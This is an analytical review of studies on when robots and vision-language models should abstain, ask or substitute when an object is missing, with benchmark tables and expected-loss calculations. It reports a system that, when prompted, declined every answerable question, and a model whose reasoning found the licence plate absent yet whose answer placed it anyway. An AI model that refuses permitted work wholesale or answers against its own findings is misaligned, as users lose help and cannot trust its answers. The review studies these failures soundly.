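*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents AbstainEQA, a test that uses questions instead of instructions. An agent watches a recording of a home, or explores the home itself, before answering. The agent should answer 1,636 of the questions and decline the other 1,636. One type of unanswerable question presupposes an absent object, such as "What material is the teddy bear on the bed?" when there is no teddy bear.

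Humans declined to answer 91.17% of the unanswerable questions, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 42.79%. For questions with a false presupposition, humans declined 94.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 39.7%, and GPT-5 declined only 13.2%.

Wu and colleagues also added a coarse-grained and a fine-grained prompt about abstaining to two systems. The last column of this table is calculated from the precision and recall they report.

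| System and prompt | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original | 28.6% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, coarse | 75.9% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine | 61.9% | 41% |
| HM-EQA (explores), original | 27.2% | 21% |
| HM-EQA (explores), coarse | 81.5% | 65% |
| HM-EQA (explores), fine | 99.5% | 100% |

With the fine-grained prompt, HM-EQA declined 183 of the 184 unanswerable questions, but it also declined all 184 answerable ones. That behavior would score almost perfectly on RoboAbstention, which has no feasible instructions. The models that Yeke and colleagues prompted are much stronger than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is small and old, so they may well be better at telling feasible requests from infeasible ones. But 93.6% can't be taken as a success rate until somebody repeats the test with feasible instructions mixed in.

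After Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples, it declined 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and rarely refused answerable ones. It did just as well when they replaced the images with random ones, because it had learned how unanswerable questions tend to be worded, for instance that many begin with "who". The wording of "fold the shirt" doesn't show whether the shirt is there, since an owner might say it with or without a shirt on the bed. To learn the difference, a model needs examples of the same instruction with and without the object, which the IVA experiment also lacked.

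Results from one of these tests don't carry over well to another. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most cautious model on RoboAbstention but mentioned 62% of the missing objects in *HEAL*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer about 1% of the unanswerable questions on AbstainEQA, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, abstained for 59.4% of the missing objects on RoboAbstention. This difference is probably due partly to the newer model and partly to the prompt and answer format.

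It is also uncertain how often robots would face such requests. Wu and colleagues had 50 people watch videos of homes and write 500 questions for a robot, and judged that 32.4% of the questions lacked the context needed to answer them. That figure covers all five of their types of such questions, including those about matters of taste and things the robot would have to open, so the share with a missing object must be smaller.

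### When something in the room resembles the missing object

None of these tests specifically covers a missing shirt when a towel is present. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of case using ordinary photographs and general vision-language models, not robots. For each of 258 photographs, a model picked an object that was clearly present, such as a newspaper, and a similar-looking one that wasn't, such as a magazine. The researchers then asked ten models four kinds of question.

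| Question | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the real object there? | "Is the newspaper in the image?" | 97.4% |
| Is the lookalike there? | "Is the magazine in the image?" | 77.8% |
| Where is some other absent object? | "Is the television in the upper or lower half?" | 72.8% |
| Where is the lookalike? | "Is the magazine in the upper or lower half?" | 43.5% |

To get the last two right, a model could not accept the premise that the object was there. Replacing an ordinary absent object with a lookalike lowered accuracy by 29 points. If robot planners are affected similarly, RoboAbstention's figures for rubber ducks overstate how well planners would handle missing shirts and towels.

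The second and fourth rows suggest a remedy. Models were much better at rejecting the magazine when asked whether it was there than when the question assumed it was. A robot could therefore ask its VLM "Is there a shirt in this picture?" before showing it the instruction. This would still fail for about a fifth of lookalikes, but it takes only one extra query.

A defender of the models could argue that someone who asks about "the magazine" while looking at a newspaper has probably used the wrong word, so answering "in the lower half" gives her what she wanted. In Donnellan's terms, she would be using the description referentially. A better answer would be "I see a newspaper, not a magazine, and it's in the lower half", because it gives her the location and also corrects her if she really meant a magazine. One model, Seed-2.0-Lite, often answered roughly like this. These answers were hard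 to grade, and the model's accuracy on the lookalike questions was 68.6% according to one AI judge and 54.3% according to a stricter one.

### Longer reasoning

One might expect a planner that thinks for longer to notice more. In these tests it usually declined less.

| Test and model | Measure | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboAbstention, GPT-5.4 Mini | Abstained, missing object | 12.7% | 4.6% |
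| AbstainEQA, Qwen3-VL-32B | Unanswerable questions declined | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| *PVFH-Bench*, average of five models | Lookalike premise rejected | 60.9% | 40.2% |
| *HEAL*, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Missing objects mentioned, whole list swapped | 47.1% | 61.9% |

In the last row, a higher figure is worse. On RoboAbstention, the figure fell steadily as reasoning increased, from 12.7% with none to 9.4%, 7.0% and finally 4.6% at the highest setting. Part of this decline could come from plans to search for the object and then fetch it, which the judge tends to count as acting. On AbstainEQA, reasoning also reduced needless refusals by Qwen3-VL-32B from about 4% of answerable questions to 2%, so it seems to have made the model more willing to answer whether or not it should.

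A model can detect that an object is missing and still answer as if it were there. In one example published by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-Plus was asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign, in a picture with no licence plate. In its reasoning, the model confidently identified the plate as missing, but then wrote "But I have to answer the question". It considered which of the visible signs the user might have mistaken for a plate, and answered that the plate was on the right. With reasoning switched on, more than two-thirds of the models' errors on lookalike questions involved objects that the same model had correctly reported absent when asked directly.

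The model detected that the plate was missing but failed afterwards, as with the cat and the trousers. Someone who read only its final answer would miss this. In such cases, letting the planner stop or ask once it has found that something is missing would help more than improving its vision.

### A planner that can ask

ONTOPLAN queries a database of the scene and can return a question to the user. Nam and colleagues gave it ten infeasible tasks, including the one about the missing skateboard. It asked for clarification or an alternative in nine and made a plan for the wrong object or goal in one. It ran on GPT-4o, which had mentioned 61% of the missing objects in *HEAL*'s hardest condition. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and Nam and colleagues warn against drawing statistical conclusions from ten cases. Still, the result suggests that the same model can do much better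 when an empty search result leads to a question.

Two other planners in the same study, SayPlan and DELTA, used the same language model but had no way to ask. SayPlan returned no plan for seven of the tasks and a misdirected plan for three. DELTA returned no plan for eight, a misdirected plan for one and a plan that couldn't be executed for one. Returning no plan is better than fetching the wrong thing, but it isn't evidence that these planners noticed the missing object, because SayPlan also returned no plan for 34% of the 150 feasible tasks, and DELTA for 56%.

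ONTOPLAN reached the goal in eight of ten ambiguous tasks, such as fetching a book without being told which one, when a person answered its questions. That fell to one of ten when it instead received an automatic message to make reasonable assumptions.

ONTOPLAN returned a plan for 149 of the 150 feasible tasks, so it doesn't decline everything as HM-EQA does. But on those tasks, every question it asked got the same automatic reply telling it to carry on. Its success rate therefore doesn't show how often it would have interrupted an owner with an unnecessary question, such as one about a shirt that was lying on the bed.

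## What a question costs and what a wrong substitute costs

A needless question about a shirt that is lying on the bed takes a few seconds of the owner's time. If the robot brings her an unwanted sweater, she has to walk back to the wardrobe, and if it cuts up the wrong garment, she loses the garment. Because these losses differ so much, one can argue that a robot should have no default response to a missing object, and should instead estimate what the user would lose from each response in each case and choose the one with the smallest loss.

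*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) develops this idea for LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's e-mail program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar with the appointment filled in.

Several of Horvitz's twelve design principles also apply to robots. A system should weigh the disruption of bothering the user needlessly, which is greater when she is absorbed in something else. It should make its wrong guesses easy for her to reject. When it is unsure, it should do less but do it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. Similarly, a robot that can't tell which of two sweaters its owner would prefer could lay both on the bed.

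### The break-even rule

Horvitz compares the options by expected utility. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, then

EU(act) = p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted).

The equations for asking and doing nothing have the same form. Each gives a straight line when plotted against p, and the best option at a given p is the one whose line is highest. Typically, the robot should do nothing when p is low, act when it is high, and ask in between.

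For a missing shirt, it is easier to count costs in seconds of the owner's time. Suppose she tells the robot to bring her a shirt, and it finds no shirt but does find a sweater. Let p be the chance that she would accept the sweater, L the cost to her of getting it when she doesn't want it, and c the cost of a question. Assume that she answers correctly and that the robot then does what she wants. Asking always costs c. Bringing the sweater costs nothing if she accepts it and L if she doesn't, or (1 − p)L on average. So the robot should bring the sweater without asking only when

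(1 − p)L < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c/L.

L excludes the inconvenience of having no shirt, because she has that problem whatever the robot does. Some invented figures show how much the threshold changes.

| Substitution | c | L | Substitute without asking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel instead of a shirt | 20 s | 10 s | 0 |
| Fetch a sweater instead of a shirt | 20 s | 120 s | 0.83 |
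| Cut up another garment for rags | 20 s | 5,000 s | 0.996 |

In the first row, the worst outcome is a folded towel that the owner can shake out in ten seconds. A question is more trouble for her than that, so the robot should never ask. But if she almost certainly doesn't want the towel folded, the robot should stop without folding it, an option the rule leaves out.

To include stopping, let M be what the owner loses if the robot gives up when she would have welcomed the substitute. Her average loss from stopping is then pM, so asking is better than stopping when p > c/M. If M is 200 seconds for the sweater, the robot should stop when p is below 0.10, ask when p is between 0.10 and 0.83, and bring the sweater when p is higher.

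Now suppose the owner is on a work call, and she loses 80 seconds to an interruption instead of 20. Asking is then better than stopping only if p is above 0.40, and better than bringing the sweater only if p is below 0.33, so the robot should not ask at any value of p. It should bring the sweater if p is above L/(L + M), or 0.375, and stop otherwise. A longer interruption therefore doesn't always make the robot more cautious, because at some values of p it now brings the sweater when it would otherwise have asked.

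The robot could also call out as it sets off, "I can't find a shirt, so I'm bringing a sweater." Suppose this takes five seconds to hear and lets the owner stop a wrong delivery early enough to reduce L from 120 seconds to 40. The average time lost is then 5 + 40(1 − p) seconds, which is less than the 20 seconds for a question whenever p is above 0.63. The announcement therefore makes substitution worthwhile in some cases where the robot would otherwise have had to ask.

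### What overconfidence does to the rule

The robot has to estimate p. Suppose it estimates 0.95 for the sweater, but owners accept the sweater in only 70% of the cases where it gives that estimate. Because 0.95 is above the 0.83 threshold, the robot substitutes the sweater. If its estimate were right, it would lose an average of 0.05 × 120 = 6 seconds by substituting. It actually loses an average of 0.30 × 120 = 36 seconds, which is more than the 20 seconds a question would take.

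When the stakes are higher, a much smaller error in the robot's confidence matters. If the robot is 0.999 confident that it should cut up a garment, but the true probability is 0.99, it expects an average loss of 5 seconds and causes one of 50. This error would also be very hard for a designer to detect. To be 95% confident that fewer than one substitute in 250 is wrong, she would need to see about 750 in a row without a mistake, which would mean letting the robot cut up 750 garments. For acts like this, no practical amount of testing can show that the robot is right often enough to meet the threshold.

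The GPT models in the *AmbiK* tests were overconfident in much this way.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that infers what they want and acts on it can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. This is a theoretical argument for substitution. But the paper also analyses how performance degrades when the robot is wrong about which features the person cares about, and suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience. A robot that judges sweaters by warmth and size could be right about both and still bring the one that the owner's former husband gave her, and more data about warmth and size wouldn't correct that error.

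### If the shirt was there after all

So far p has assumed that there is no shirt. If there is one and the robot missed it, the owner will almost certainly reject the sweater. The robot should therefore multiply two probabilities:

p = P(no shirt) × P(she accepts the sweater, if there is no shirt).

In the earlier search example, the probability of a shirt in the bedroom is still 0.23 after one failed search. Even if the owner would accept the sweater 95% of the time when there is no shirt, p is only 0.77 × 0.95 = 0.73, so the robot should ask. If a second search also fails, the probability of a shirt falls to 0.06, p rises to 0.89, and the robot can bring the sweater.

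In this example, searching a second time is better than asking at once as long as the search delays the owner by less than 10 seconds. The search has an 18% chance of finding the shirt, in which case the robot makes no mistake. Otherwise the robot brings the sweater, which loses the owner about 12 seconds on average. The expected loss, not counting the search itself, is therefore about 10 seconds, compared with 20 for asking at once.

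Asking is also more useful when the robot may have overlooked the shirt, because the owner can point it out before the robot does anything else. If the robot announces a substitution instead, she can point out the shirt only after the robot has started the wrong task.

### CATWAY: deriving the thresholds from losses

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a system that makes this kind of calculation before a robot acts on an instruction. The system classes an instruction as clear if the robot can carry it out as given, ambiguous if several readings would lead to different actions, infeasible if the robot lacks an object, place or ability it needs, and unsafe if carrying it out would break a safety rule or the speaker isn't authorised to give it. The robot can carry out the instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and Derner assigns a loss to each combination of category and response.

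| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

CATWAY estimates the probability of each condition, multiplies it by the losses and chooses the response with the lowest total. For example, if an instruction is 60% likely to be clear and 40% likely to be infeasible, executing it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, asking 1.0 and refusing 2.4, so the robot asks. If it is 80% likely to be infeasible, the losses are 2.4, 1.0 and 0.8, and the robot refuses. In general, it executes when

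p_clear > 5 p_ambiguous + 2 p_infeasible + 18 p_unsafe,

and refuses when 4 p_infeasible + 5 p_unsafe > 3. An operator who thinks that questions are more expensive can change the table without retraining anything.

This scheme does not include substitution as a response. It treats an instruction with a missing object as infeasible, so refusing is always the best response, and it penalizes asking as much as a needless question about a clear instruction. But Derner's household examples of infeasible instructions name an absent variant of something in view, such as another flavour or material, and these are the cases where a person is most likely to accept a substitute. Someone who asks for a cotton shirt when there is only a linen one would usually prefer being offered the linen shirt to a refusal. To account for this, the table would need a row for substituting and separate columns for users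 who would accept the substitute and users who wouldn't.

Getting usable probabilities was harder than choosing the losses. Derner had a language model classify each instruction ten times and counted the votes. All ten votes agreed on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the model, so the count rarely distinguished a safe guess from a doubtful one. CATWAY therefore also has the model rate the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A logistic regression, fitted on 432 labelled household instructions, combines the votes and ratings into four probabilities.

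The difficulty with votes alone is easy to see when all ten are for "clear". The system shouldn't conclude that the instruction is certainly clear, so it adds a small number ν to the count for every condition:

p_clear = (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν).

With Derner's losses, the robot executes only if ν is below 5/12. At that threshold, the probability is about 0.89 for "clear" and 0.036 for each of the others. The 0.036 for "unsafe" matters most, because the rule multiplies it by 18. The calibration data determine ν, which was slightly too high for two of the six model configurations. With those two, a version that relied on votes alone asked about every clear instruction in all the tests. One of them, Gemma 4 without reasoning, voted unanimously for "clear" 42 times in two new settings and was right every time, so underconfidence led to 42 needless questions.

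Derner fitted CATWAY on the household instructions and then tested it without further changes, using small models from three families (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step. The models answered in November 2026. One test used 441 other household instructions, many in matched pairs, such as a clear and an ambiguous version of the same kitchen task. Another covered two settings, a production cell with a robot arm and an indoor delivery robot. Derner wrote 25 tasks for each of these two settings, with four versions of each task, one per condition, so the conditions can be compared on the same task. The last test used TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home navigation instructions by other researchers.

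For comparison, he prompted the models directly to choose between executing, asking and refusing, with and without the loss table. He also had them just write a plan for the robot. Another method applied conformal prediction to the ten votes. The table shows the average loss per instruction.

| Method | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal prediction on the votes | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
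| Prompt with the loss table | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Prompt without the loss table | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |
| Model writes a plan | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |

CATWAY had a significantly lower loss than the two prompts and the plan-writing model in all 18 household comparisons, in 9 of 18 in the new settings and in 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. It was never significantly worse. But it had the advantage of learning from 432 labelled examples and using eleven model outputs per decision instead of one. Conformal prediction, fitted on the same examples, did about as well as CATWAY outside the household setting.

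CATWAY didn't execute any of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model. Models given the prompt with the loss table executed unsafe instructions in four of 852 attempts, and Derner notes that a difference this small could be due to chance.

The low losses came with more caution. In the household test, the robot executed only 72% of the clear instructions and would have questioned or refused the rest, whereas with the prompt that had no loss table it executed 92%. The extra caution is worthwhile only if a needless question is really a fifth as bad as guessing wrongly about an ambiguous instruction. When Derner doubled the loss for a needless question and raised the loss for asking about infeasible and unsafe instructions by one point each, CATWAY's average household loss rose from 0.277 to 0.432, though it still did better than the prompts.

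Derner states that the losses express a preference and aren't estimates. The experiment also used only text, and no robot carried out a plan. In a follow-up round, a script answered the robot's questions by clarifying ambiguous instructions and confirming all the others ("Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead."). The script had no reply that accepted a substitute for a missing object.

### Asking for an answer or for a demonstration

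Some questions make more work for the user than others. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) distinguishes a question the user can answer in a sentence from a request to take the controls and show the robot what to do.

In this system, the robot's policy first proposes ten possible movements. A network predicts how each would change the scene, and a VLM describes the results in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". The VLM then compares these descriptions with the instruction, and conformal prediction determines which options remain possible. The options considered always include "none of the above". If only one movement remains, the robot executes it. If several options remain, it asks the user what she meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks her to steer the arm and later learns from her corrections.

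A VLM tends to be too sure when all the proposed movements are alike. Told to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", with ten movements that all lead to the right-hand hole, it readily chooses one of them and doesn't consider that she may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it list the possible intentions θ first and judge the options y under each:

P(y | instruction) = Σ_θ P(y | θ) · P(θ | instruction).

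If there is a reasonable chance that she is left-handed, "none of the above" gets some of the probability. The same step could help when there is no shirt and all ten of the robot's movements lead to the towel, because the VLM would have to list what the owner might want before seeing the options.

The researchers tested the system on a real robot arm that put a cup into one of two bins or a block into one of two holes. When instructions for the cup were ambiguous, an earlier method without calibration raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over the policy alone. Calibration with questions added another 15 points, which is only three more successes in 20 trials.

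They also measured human help as a share of the steps in each attempt. For the cup, this share was 0.06 with their system, 0.10 when a person watched and intervened at will, and 0.16 when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. For the block, the shares were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.26. They counted a question as one step of steering, reasoning that answering is easier than taking the controls. This is a reasonable assumption about c, but the comparison depends on it.

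The cup and the block were always there. When "none of the above" is the only option left, Yuan and colleagues' system concludes that the policy isn't skilled enough. If the robot were looking for a shirt that wasn't there, the system could reach the same conclusion and ask the owner to steer the arm to it. It would need to check for the object before asking for this more demanding kind of help.

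### What user studies have measured

The rule needs values for c, L and p, and most systems simply assume them. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, describe a drone that plans its questions to an operator as cheaply as possible. Their method charges λ₁ for each interruption and λ₂ for each object that the operator has to check. It then looks for the set of objects U to ask about that minimises

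λ₁ + |U| λ₂ + (expected cost of any later questions).

If an interruption takes 15 seconds and each item adds 5, a household robot could ask about the drawer and the sweater together in 25 seconds. Asking about the drawer alone takes 20 seconds, plus another 20 if the robot then has to ask about the sweater. Asking separately is faster on average only if the second question is less than 25% likely to be necessary. Fang and colleagues report that their method reduced interaction cost by 51.9% with no failed tasks, but the designer chose the values that make up this cost.

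Horvitz's team studied when to interrupt by recording how long several LookOut users spent on a message before opening the calendar. Users spent longer on long messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers until the user had probably finished reading. A robot could similarly wait until its owner puts down the phone before interrupting.

People can also answer wrongly, and how often they do depends on the question. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close it, and rank the object's features by how memorable and useful they were for identifying it. Printed text and colour ranked high in most categories, while material and size ranked low. Their system asks about the feature that best separates the candidates and uses the ranking to break ties. In a scene with several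 stuffed animals, it asked, "Which stuffed animal would you like: the gray, white, or brown one?"

In a test on scenes of everyday objects from a university campus, other participants answered one question from each of three methods and ranked the questions by how easy they were to answer.

| Who chose the wording | Target identified after one question | Average rank for ease (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
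| Terashima and colleagues' system | 88.5% | 1.36 |
| A VLM, free to ask anything | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| A VLM, limited to one feature | 73.7% | 1.97 |

People found the free VLM's questions the hardest to answer, but those questions led to more objects being identified than the limited VLM's shorter ones.

The failures aren't all wrong answers from users. After each answer, a VLM had to mark the target in the picture, and some of the failures were probably its mistakes. But even if users were responsible for every failure, it would make little difference to the sweater. If an owner wrongly accepts an unsuitable substitute with probability e, asking costs c + (1 − p)eL, and the threshold becomes

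p > 1 − c / ((1 − e)L).

Unreliable answers make a question slightly less worth asking. The threshold for the sweater falls from 0.83 to 0.81 with the best method's e of 0.115, and to 0.77 with the worst method's e of 0.263.

Wrong answers matter much more when the robot is going to cut up a garment. If p is 0.70 and e is 0.115, the expected loss even after a question is 0.30 × 0.115 × 5,000, or about 170 seconds. A single "yes" from the next room isn't enough, so the robot should bring her the garment to see before cutting it.

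A question can also save time later. In *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog*, Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues (2019) used clarification dialogues with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to improve how a robot parses commands and connects words such as "red" to objects. They then transferred what it had learned to a physical robot. If the owner's answer about the sweater also tells the robot what to do next time, the time saved later offsets some of the 20 seconds the question takes. I found no reliable figure for how many questions a household would put up with.

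### How people judge refusals

There is more research on robots that refuse commands, but most of it concerns commands that are wrong or dangerous. Derner cites a 2026 user study by Horter and colleagues in which people preferred a robot that tries something to one that refuses. If that holds for missing objects, M is larger than an estimate based only on lost time, and a robot should be less willing to give up without offering anything.

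*Beyond Justification* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2026) suggests that people may trust a robot more if its refusal includes a constructive elaboration. If a shirt is missing, for example, the robot could offer to check the dryer.

The reasons a robot gives for refusing matter too. Zhu and Williams presented people with commands that a robot both shouldn't and couldn't carry out, and varied how serious each problem was. Their results suggest that the robot should always mention the moral reason when it refuses, and in some contexts its inability as well. In the earlier case of the teenager who wants his sister's shirt cut up, a robot that says only that it can't find the shirt leaves out the more important reason, which is that cutting it up would be wrong.

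*When Robots Say No* (2025) combines a simulation with a survey about unsafe commands. In the simulation, a policy that always complied did something unsafe 70.2% of the time. A policy trained by trial and error reduced this to 0.5% but refused about 19 times per episode. Simple rules refused about 11 times per episode and left the unsafe rate at about 25%. Only 78% of the trained policy's refusals were justified, compared with 86% to 91% for the rules. The trained policy still had by far the highest trust score, 0.98 out of 1, but that score comes from the simulation's own model of trust, so it doesn't show that real people would tolerate so many refusals. Most of the survey's respondents were in Ukraine, and the paper presents the survey results as starting estimates for others to revise.

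### The missing values of L and p

No measurement of L or p for household substitutions has turned up. The closest evidence on p comes from the ARMAR-III simulation, in which users accepted four of the six replacements that the kitchen robot proposed. The 95% confidence interval for that proportion is about 0.22 to 0.96. With the invented costs for the sweater, the robot should ask at the lower end and substitute at the upper end, so the result doesn't settle whether it should ask, even in the easier of the two examples. Other experiments on substitutes recorded whether experts or volunteers considered an object suitable, not whether the person who asked for something else would accept it.

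Robots that ask could supply the missing data for p. Each time a robot offers a sweater, it can store its estimate of p with the owner's answer, which it wouldn't get if it substituted without telling anyone. After a few hundred offers, a designer can check whether owners accept 95% of the substitutes that the robot rates at 0.95.

L is harder to measure. If the robot picks the wrong sweater, a researcher could time how long people take to put it back and find something else. That wouldn't work for a shirt the robot has cut up, especially one that belonged to somebody's father, because time spent shopping for a replacement doesn't measure the loss.
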